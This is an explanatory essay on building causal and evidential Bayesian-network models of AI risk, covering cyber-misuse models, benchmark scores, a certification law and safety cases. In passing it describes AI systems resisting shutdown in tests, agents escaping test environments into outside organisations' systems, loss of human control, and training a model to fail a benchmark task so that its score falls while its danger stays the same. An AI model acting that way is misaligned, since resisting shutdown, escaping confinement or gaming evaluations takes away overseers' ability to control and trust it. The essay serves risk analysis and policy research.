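The most detailed networks concern people who misuse AI to attack computers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual loss, as in this example with invented figures:

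| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $52.8 million |

Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the four factors with Shapley values, a method of sharing out credit. They use logarithms because the factors multiply, so each factor's share depends on how many times larger it has become. The probability of success gets 48% of the credit here, but this share doesn't measure the effect of an intervention. If better defences brought the probability back to 5%, the loss would fall to $33 million, which would remove 60% of the increase. The loss might fall further, because Murray and colleagues expect a high success rate to attract more attackers.

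They break the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access, moving through the victim's network and extracting data. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in its scenario does. Where a tactic can use several techniques, the attacker may need all of them to work, may try them all and need only one to work, or may have to choose one.

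Most of these links are causal. An attacker who can't get into a network can't move through it, so a company that blocks half of all break-ins should halve the number of successful attacks, provided that attackers don't find another way in. Some steps, though, have no adjustable probability. Murray and colleagues often set the probability of success at 100% for reconnaissance, the search for a suitable victim. Good reconnaissance is then represented by higher probabilities for later tactics, and a complete failure by fewer attempts. The effect of a company hiding information about its staff would have to be modelled through those later probabilities or the number of attempts.

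Experts estimated each tactic's probability of success assuming the previous tactic had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this gives the right total probability because every tactic is necessary. That is correct if attackers start each tactic only after all the earlier ones have worked, but Murray and colleagues also say that the order in the calculation need not match the order of the attack. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three tactics with probability 0.9, the rest succeed with probability 0.3, and everybody tries all three. All three tactics succeed in 37.8% of cases, but conditioning each tactic only on the previous one gives 33.8%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network has too few parameters for "arbitrary inference", such as finding the probability of one tactic given another, and is suitable only for calculating the total.

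### How experts estimated the effect of AI

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered a scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies and estimated ten quantities in it, supposing that attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Each expert made 50 estimates and revised them after a discussion led by forecasters.

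For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results. On the ransomware scenario, which both the human and the simulated experts assessed, Claude's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the rise Claude predicted.

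With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. In some cases they predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

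The experts nevertheless answered a causal question, which compared attackers who have an AI of a certain ability with attackers who have no useful AI, while defenders stay the same. Their answers therefore bear on policies that would give attackers such an AI or keep it from them.

### Lowering a score

In the finished network, however, the arrows into these quantities come from the benchmark scores. Each score is a root node (a node without parents), and its value is the hardest task the AI can solve. Murray and colleagues describe the arrows only as conditional dependencies, and their glossary defines an indicator such as a score as "indirect evidence for risk". On that reading, the network works as intended when somebody tests an AI, enters its score and reads off the expected loss.

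The model becomes misleading if someone uses it to predict the effect of changing the score. The score is a root node, with no incoming arrows to erase, so the truncated factorisation gives the same answer for setting the score as for learning it. That would be correct if nothing outside the model caused the score, but the AI's ability does, and it also affects the attacks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks succeed 30% of the time with help from a capable AI, and 10% of the time with a weaker AI or none. A capable AI solves a certain benchmark task with probability 0.9 and a weaker one with probability 0.1. The developers of a new AI think it equally likely to be capable or weak. If it solves the task, their credence that it is capable rises to 0.9, and they should expect 28% of attacks to succeed. If it fails, they should expect 12%. In this case it solves the task, and the developers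 then consider what to do:

| What the developers do | Result of a second test | Success rate read off the second score | Success rate to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Solves the task | 28% | 28% |
| Train the AI to fail this one task | Fails | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the ability behind it | Usually fails | 12% | 10% |
| Keep the AI from four attackers in five | Solves the task | 28% | 13.6% |

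Training the AI to fail the task changes the score but not the danger, as with the suppressed warning sign. Restricting access changes the danger without changing the score, so a regulator who looked only at scores would give the developers no credit for it. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access, because users can still get around the safeguards of even the best models. They suggest that a future version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets access. The policy in the last row would then change a number in the network.

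The two benchmarks are also drawn as unconnected root nodes, which wrongly treats two signs of one hypothesis as independent. This is harmless when both scores have been measured. But if an analyst represents a future AI by entering a separate range of possible scores for each benchmark, the network will overstate the probability of systems that are excellent at one and poor at the other.

### A network for setting thresholds

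AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a system, but these rely on terms like "meaningful" help to attackers and give no probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such wording with a Bayesian network. The network would cover AI abilities, attackers' behaviour and defences, and end in a node with states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable". That last node labels ranges of risk, so changing where "intolerable" begins would not reduce the risk.

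Jackson and colleagues say that a network's structure "explicitly encodes the causal relationships between variables". In their example, an AI's autonomy influences how far attackers can scale up an attack. This link is plausibly causal, because attackers need less labour if the AI can work alone. But they also define edges more loosely, as "probabilistic interactions and influences", and allow modellers to find them from data. Data alone may not show which way an edge should point, as with the barometer and the storm.

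Only some of the proposed uses require the arrows to be causal. Inferring the likely causes of an observed attack works in any Bayesian network with correct probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also want to explore "what-if" scenarios by entering hypothetical states for the nodes, and to find which defence would reduce the risk most. Entering a state is conditioning, so if companies buy better email filters when they face more phishing, the filters can look useless, much as safety investment looked harmful. The analyst can correct this by erasing the arrow from phishing to filters.

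This proposal mostly uses benchmarks more safely. Modellers use them, along with expert opinion and red teaming (in which testers play the attacker), to help set probabilities, such as the probability that an AI writes expert-quality phishing messages. A score used this way changes someone's opinion of the AI and is not itself a node whose value a policymaker could try to lower. However, Jackson and colleagues also write of mapping benchmark results onto nodes, which would bring the problem back if those nodes had arrows leading to harm.

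They suggest several tests of whether a finished network is valid. Experts would judge whether it appears to measure the right thing and covers the important variables, and modellers would check whether its results agree with other measures of risk and predict new incidents. A network with some arrows reversed could pass all of these tests. Another test, which compares the network's structure with the known stages of cyberattacks, could expose a reversed arrow between two stages. None of the tests checks what happens after an intervention.

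### What 22 experts left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, includes a comparison of the two approaches by members of both projects. It describes the nine cyberattack models as following particular attacks in detail to estimate the damage, and the threshold approach as covering a wider system, including its defences, to estimate whether the risk has crossed a limit. The participants did not choose between them and largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because deciding whether an AI has crossed a threshold and deciding which safeguards work best may need different structures. A modeller can judge the danger from benchmark scores that indicate it without causing it, but choosing safeguards requires causal arrows.

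The workshop paper also says that Bayesian networks "make causal structure explicit". Its example is an attack in which each stage depends on the success of the one before, and the arrows between those stages are causal. In general, though, a Bayesian network makes causal structure explicit only if its author drew every arrow to match that structure. An arrow from a benchmark score to the success of an attack is just as explicit, but it represents an inference. The same paper says that benchmarks are most useful as signs that a capability exists, and that they do not measure how likely or harmful its use would be.

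The participants also found no agreement on whether a fault tree, a Bayesian network or another diagram suits a given risk. They worried about the number of relationships a model has to include, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Most models also describe a single moment, so they leave out the feedback loops that arise as attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Since nobody can cover every scenario, the total risk estimates may be lower bounds, which makes them a poor basis for declaring an AI safe.

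One suggestion was to compare several models and check whether the same safeguard ranks best in each, even if their estimates of the risk differ. Such agreement is reassuring if the models could have produced different rankings. But if every model wrongly includes a benchmark score as a cause, lowering the score may look like a good safeguard in all of them.

Validating these models is hard because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The workshop paper proposes checking whether a model's results stay stable when its inputs vary, which shows where better data would help but can't show whether an arrow is causal. Its more promising proposal is to test parts of a model with randomised trials. Researchers already measure how much novices gain from using an AI on a hacking task. If they assign access to the AI at random, they can attribute a difference in success between the groups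 to that access and compare it with the risk model's estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that such trials cannot measure future systems and that nobody can run a realistic one with state spies.

### What incidents can test

Incidents are another kind of evidence. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025 that the AI company Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign to AI. Both cases support the arrow from access to a capable AI to successful attacks, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI, which a modeller needs to know to give the arrow a number. Incident reports in general have this weakness. According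 to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, they often omit which tools the attackers used, and it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from that of the people involved.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems bear on different arrows. They are evidence that today's agents can carry out several stages of an attack in a row and that confinement can fail. Confinement failure is one of the boxes in ASI-PATH, although these agents were not superintelligent. The incidents provide little information about how many criminals will use AI or how often, because no criminal started them. The nine cyberattack models cannot represent such events, because every scenario begins with a human attacker. A model that included them would need one arrow to the harm from the decision to run a test and another from the precautions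 around the test. Those arrows would be causal, because developers could have prevented the harm by not running the test or by isolating the agents better, whereas changing the agents' scores afterwards would not have prevented it.

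## Keeping evidence and causes apart in one model

A single model can contain test results, analogies, definitions and policies, as long as its author works out what each one contributes. Suppose an analyst has sketched her worries about AI as a graph with six arrows:

- systems resist being switched off → alignment is hard
- human evolution → AI takeoff is fast
- alignment is hard → people lose control
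- AI takeoff is fast → people lose control
- certification → people lose control
- people lose control → catastrophe

The sketch records her reasons well enough, but she can't use it to find out what certification would achieve, because she used the same kind of arrow for a warning sign, an analogy, a policy and a definition.

### Rebuilding the graph

She first restates each node as a dated event or state. "Certification" becomes a law, in force from 2029, that requires developers to prove a system is aligned before they deploy it. "People lose control" becomes a permanent loss of control before 2040. For "Alignment is hard", she writes that the training methods in use in 2027 often give systems goals their developers did not intend. She specifies the methods of 2027 because the shortcomings of those available in 2030 could not cause a test result in 2027. This state comes before both the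 test and the law, so the law can't change it.

Next she asks what an intervention on the first node of each arrow would change:

| Arrow in the sketch | What an intervention would change | Arrow in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance in a test → alignment is hard | Training a system to pass the test would leave its other goals as they were | Unintended goals → resistance in the test |
| Human evolution → fast takeoff | A different past for humans would not alter how AI improves | A general fact about minds → both |
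| Alignment is hard → people lose control | Better training would mean that developers deploy fewer misaligned systems | Unintended goals → misaligned deployment → loss of control |
| Fast takeoff → people lose control | A slower takeoff would give people time to react | The same |
| Certification → people lose control | The law would stop some deployments | Law → misaligned deployment |
| People lose control → catastrophe | Nothing beyond the loss of control itself | A fixed function |

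The arrow that ran from the warning sign to the hypothesis now runs the other way, making the sign an effect of the hypothesis. *Taxonomy, Structure, and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning* (2013) does not require a network's links to be causal, but in most cases it recommends asking experts for the probability of an effect given its cause.

The analogy can't be reversed in the same way, because neither case influences the other. But both depend on whether small changes to a mind can bring large gains in ability, which she doesn't know. She makes that unknown a common parent of the two. Before considering evolution, she gives a credence of one third to the claim that small changes can bring large gains. She thinks an abrupt rise in human ability was twice as likely if the claim is true, and she reads the record as showing such a rise, so her credence goes up to one half. She gives a fast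 takeoff a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it's false, or 0.5 overall. The 0.8 is below 1 because AI systems may differ from brains.

"Catastrophe" is defined as true if people go extinct or permanently lose control, and false otherwise, so its table contains only ones and zeros and needs no estimates. Someone who thinks that a loss of control need not be a catastrophe can change this definition without changing any of the estimated probabilities. In this small model, loss of control is the only route to catastrophe.

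The remaining figures are also invented. The analyst's credence that training often produces unintended goals is 0.4. A leading system resists in the test with probability 0.8 if training often produces such goals and 0.2 if it does not. Without the law, developers deploy a misaligned system with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.5. With the law, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.1, for a weighted average of 0.2. A misaligned deployment leads to loss of control with probability 0.3 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, or 0.2 overall. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% without the law and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% with it.

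She can now see how much the analogy matters. If she decided that evolution was no guide to AI, the probability of a fast takeoff would fall to 0.4 and the risk without the law to 9%. She leaves out another arrow that the model may need, from the common parent to unintended goals. Small changes that bring large gains in ability may also bring large changes in goals. If unintended goals had a probability of 0.6 when small changes can bring large gains in ability and 0.2 when they can't, her overall credence in them would still be 0.4, but the risk would rise to 10.6%, because fast takeoff and misaligned systems would tend to occur together.

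The last step is to report what she would believe after learning something separately from what would happen if somebody acted:

| | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run the test | 10% | 4% |
| The system resists | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| The system does not resist | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Developers train the system to pass this one test | 10% | 4% |

The two middle rows are about learning and the last row is about acting, although the last two rows have the same test result. The columns show the effect of setting the law from outside, not what somebody should conclude from hearing that lawmakers have passed it.

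### Credences over rival causal graphs

The fall from 10% to 4% assumes that developers stay where the law applies. A critic of the law draws a different graph, in which certification drives developers to countries without such a law, where they take less care. With the law in place, the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system is then 0.9 if training often produces unintended goals and 0.4 if it does not. The average is 0.6, so the risk is 12%.

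The two graphs make the same predictions about everything that happens without the law, so records from a world without it would not directly favour either one. One remedy is to evaluate the same intervention in every compatible graph, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes for Markov equivalent graphs. The paper warns that reporting the answer from only one graph can hide uncertainty that matters for the conclusion.

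If the analyst has a credence of 0.6 in her own graph and 0.4 in the critic's, the expected risk with the law is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 12% = 7.2%

*Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) calls this kind of average the posterior interventional distribution. The average here, 7.2%, is lower than 10%, so the law is worth having if it costs nothing. But neither graph gives a risk of 7.2%, and a range of "4% to 12%" would suggest that values in between are plausible, so she should report 4% and 12% with a credence for each.

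Arguments about the causal structure change these credences. For example, the critic may point out that companies in another industry moved abroad when a government began to license their products. This is a reason to believe in the arrow from the law to relocation. It is not in itself a reason to expect an AI catastrophe, so it does not belong among the nodes that lead to one. If the analyst responds by giving each graph a credence of 0.5, the expected risk with the law becomes 8%, while the risk without the law stays at 10%.

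To keep everything in one model, she can add a node for which graph is right and let it select the table for misaligned deployment. No arrow runs from the law to this node, because passing a law does not change how developers respond to laws. Adopting the law therefore leaves the credences at 0.6 and 0.4. (News that other people adopted it could change them, if those people knew something about the developers' plans.)

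Observing the law's results changes the credence in each graph. Suppose leading developers move abroad within two years with probability 0.9 if the critic's graph is right and 0.1 if the analyst's is. If they move, the credence in the critic's graph rises to 0.36/0.42, or 0.86, and the expected risk rises to 10.9%, which is higher than the 10% risk without the law. If they stay, the credence falls to 0.04/0.58, or 0.07, and the expected risk falls to 4.6%. A government that planned to repeal the law if developers moved would face an overall risk of 6.8%, provided that repeal brought the risk back to 10%, which it might not do if the developers had already settled elsewhere.

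Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, examines when it is worth averaging over graphs instead of choosing the likelier one. In the paper's example, people who attend job training are more likely to find work, either because training helps or because people with good prospects sign up for it. If an algorithm favours the first explanation with 60% confidence, the usual practice is to act as if training certainly helps. Averaging makes the most difference when both explanations are credible, they recommend very different actions, and the wrong action has serious consequences. The certification law meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third depends on the size of its drawbacks. If they are as bad as four percentage points of risk, an analyst who relies only on her own graph will expect a benefit of six points and support the law.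 Averaging over both graphs reduces the expected benefit to 2.8 points, so she should oppose it.

The analyst should average each policy's risk across the graphs rather than average the policies the graphs recommend. In another of Kaptein's examples, an action has to be large to do any good, and averaging leads to an action close to zero, which fails whichever graph is right. Kaptein presents this as a weakness of averaging, but the near-zero action comes from averaging the two graphs' recommendations. Kaptein's own formula averages the expected loss from each action, so an action that does badly under both graphs would score badly. A half-strength certificate could fail in the same way as the near-zero action, by being strict enough to drive developers abroad but too lax to catch misaligned systems.

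Kaptein also concedes that there is no general method for calculating the probability of a graph from data, and that no method works well if the suspected cause is a yes-or-no variable. The 0.6 and 0.4 are therefore judgements, like the other credences in the model. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (2021) shows that the weighted average is the best estimate of an effect when errors are penalised by their square, but notes that the weights become hard to compute as the number of possible graphs grows. Five nodes allow 29,281 acyclic graphs, so an analyst of AI risk has to consider only the few that people disagree about.

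### Safety arguments and criminal evidence

Safety engineers had already found it useful to separate arguments about a system from arguments about the evidence. Companies that build aircraft or medical devices often write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that these documents had become long and rambling because writers included anything that might bear on safety. They proposed writing two linked arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims with a direct role in "the causal chain to the hazard". A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe each step.

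Hawkins and colleagues use an insulin pump as their example. The safety argument is that the manufacturer has dealt with each hazard, such as an overdose or an electric shock. Markers on its links show where part of the confidence argument belongs. One marker concerns the document that describes the pump's design. The document might be wrong because a word processor corrupted it, somebody cited the wrong version, or a patient altered the pump. Each of these doubts weakens the reasons for believing that the list of hazards covers the pump people actually use, without adding a hazard to the list. For each doubt, the person making the argument explains how likely it is that contrary evidence exists and how much that evidence would weaken the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same weakness, as the three laboratories with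 one unsound test did.

In the certification example, the arrow from the law to fewer misaligned deployments belongs in the safety argument. So does the reliability of the certifying tests, because it affects what the law achieves. The record of other industries moving abroad belongs in the confidence argument, attached to the claim that developers will stay. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in early experience, this separation made arguments clearer and the main argument shorter. But the links in their safety argument still run between claims and the reasons for them, as in "the system is safe because each hazard is under control", so it is not a causal model and has no way to calculate the effect of an intervention.

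*A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence* (Bex, van Koppen and colleagues, 2010) goes further in mixing the two kinds of link. It combines weighing the reasons for and against each event, such as witness statements, with comparing stories, which are sequences of causally linked events that would explain the evidence. Arguments can support or attack any part of a story, including its causal links. For example, a witness's report of seeing a fire supports the event, and a firefighter's testimony that fire can cause smoke supports the causal link. Similarly, in a model of AI risk, an expert on regulation could support the arrow from the law to relocation without claiming that anybody has relocated.

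The hybrid helps people decide which story to accept, but it does not give them probabilities. *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof* (Bex and Walton, 2019) describes its version as dialectical rather than probabilistic, meaning that people accept or reject stories through argument and counterargument. An analyst of AI risk could use this method to find the strongest version of each rival graph, then assign credences herself.

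Wieten, Bex and colleagues connect such diagrams to probability in *Information Graphs and Their Use for Bayesian Network Graph Construction*. They start from the mind maps that Dutch police draw in murder cases, whose lines have no direction or label. In their example, a map links a suspect to a police report and to two possible motives. The same map could result from two different lines of reasoning. An investigator may have inferred from the report that the suspect was the killer and then looked for a motive, which would make the two motives competing explanations. Or the investigator may have started from testimony about the motives and counted both as reasons to suspect her.

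An information graph labels each link as causal or evidential. To turn it into a Bayesian network, Wieten and colleagues combine each claim and its negation into one node, keep the direction of causal links and reverse evidential ones. The labels also prevent the sprinkler error, for example by blocking the inference from a smoke machine to a fire. If two causes compete to explain the same effect, the method adds a constraint to the effect's probability table so that one can explain the other away.

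They tried the method on part of the case against Nicola Sacco, who was convicted of a 1920 murder in Massachusetts. Police officers testified that Sacco reached under his overcoat during his arrest. The prosecution inferred from this that he intended to draw a gun, then that he intended to use it, then that he intended to escape, and finally that he had a guilty conscience. Some of these links could be labelled either causal or evidential. Because the method reverses evidential links, people who label a link differently can still end up with the same network, as long as they agree which event would be the cause.

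The method produces only a first draft. It sets only a few constraints on the probabilities, and a person has to check the graph for cycles and missing links. It also assumes that the conclusion of an evidential link is the usual cause of the evidence, so it would reverse the analogy in the analyst's sketch and make AI takeoff a cause of human evolution. The finished network loses the labels, and Wieten and colleagues warn that experts misread the arrows of Bayesian networks as causes. An author who wants to use the network for policy should therefore record where each arrow came from. AMTAIR has the same problem because its format has no label for evidence. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) comes closer to keeping such a record. It requires a tag showing which of two linked claims causally depends on the other, and lets the author attach a causal model that explains the inference.

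### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help cyberattackers. They distinguish the probability stated in a safety claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, if a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 predicts sun tomorrow, the prediction is the claim, and the track record is a reason for 95% confidence in the forecaster.

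They then calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion of one fragment of the safety case requires 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This assumes the components are independent and all necessary for the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions about the future, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Those arguments would help less if they shared a weakness.

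This separation is useful, but it differs slightly from the separation between evidence and causes. One claim in the safety case is that the system would not make attackers more effective even without safeguards. That is a causal claim about what would change if attackers had the system, while the test results that support it are evidence. An assessor could be 95% confident in the claim without having decided what would follow if it were false. Suppose the risk is 1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it is unsound. The risk that matters to the developer is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. This calculation has the same form as the average over rival graphs, and it requires both risk estimates as well as the 95%.

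### What the separation costs

Rebuilding a graph takes time, and MTAIR's models already needed hundreds of hours for each argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that safety cases will improve most through a better process, not new notations and tools, and warns against treating the cases as paperwork. An analyst who labelled every arrow in a large map, whatever its use, could easily make the same mistake.

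Only the arrows that lead from the policy to the catastrophe need to be causal, as with MTAIR's plan to compare investments. Here they run from the law to misaligned deployment and on to loss of control. The rest of the graph could remain a belief network, as long as the law changes nothing in it. She has to defend that condition, since certification might slow AI progress and so affect takeoff, but this is far less work than checking every pair of nodes. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar compromise for large safety cases by advising that confidence arguments be written for the most important claims first.

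A harder objection is that experts will never agree on the causal structure, so credences over graphs only make the disagreement look precise. The analyst can partly answer this by reporting how far the credences would have to move to change the decision. If the law is free, it reduces the expected risk whenever the credence in her own graph is above 25%. A reader who rejects her credence of 0.6 can still use this threshold. She should also allow for a graph that nobody has thought of. If she gives it a credence of 0.1 and shrinks the other two in proportion, to 0.54 and 0.36, the law still reduces the expected risk unless the unknown graph implies a risk above 35%. She can't rule that out, but a critic can see how bad the unforeseen effects would have to be.

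Analysts don't need to keep evidence and causes apart if the only question is how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose lawmakers pass the law with probability 0.5 if the system resists in the test and 0.1 if it does not. The overall risk, averaged over both causal graphs, is then 9.1%, and any belief network with the same probabilities would give the same answer. It would also correctly give a risk of 8.7% on the news that the law has passed and 9.2% on the news that it has not. But if somebody publishes those last two figures side by side, readers will conclude that the law reduces the risk by half a percentage point, when in the analyst's model it reduces it by 2.8 points. The figures are so close because lawmakers are more likely to pass the law after an alarming test.
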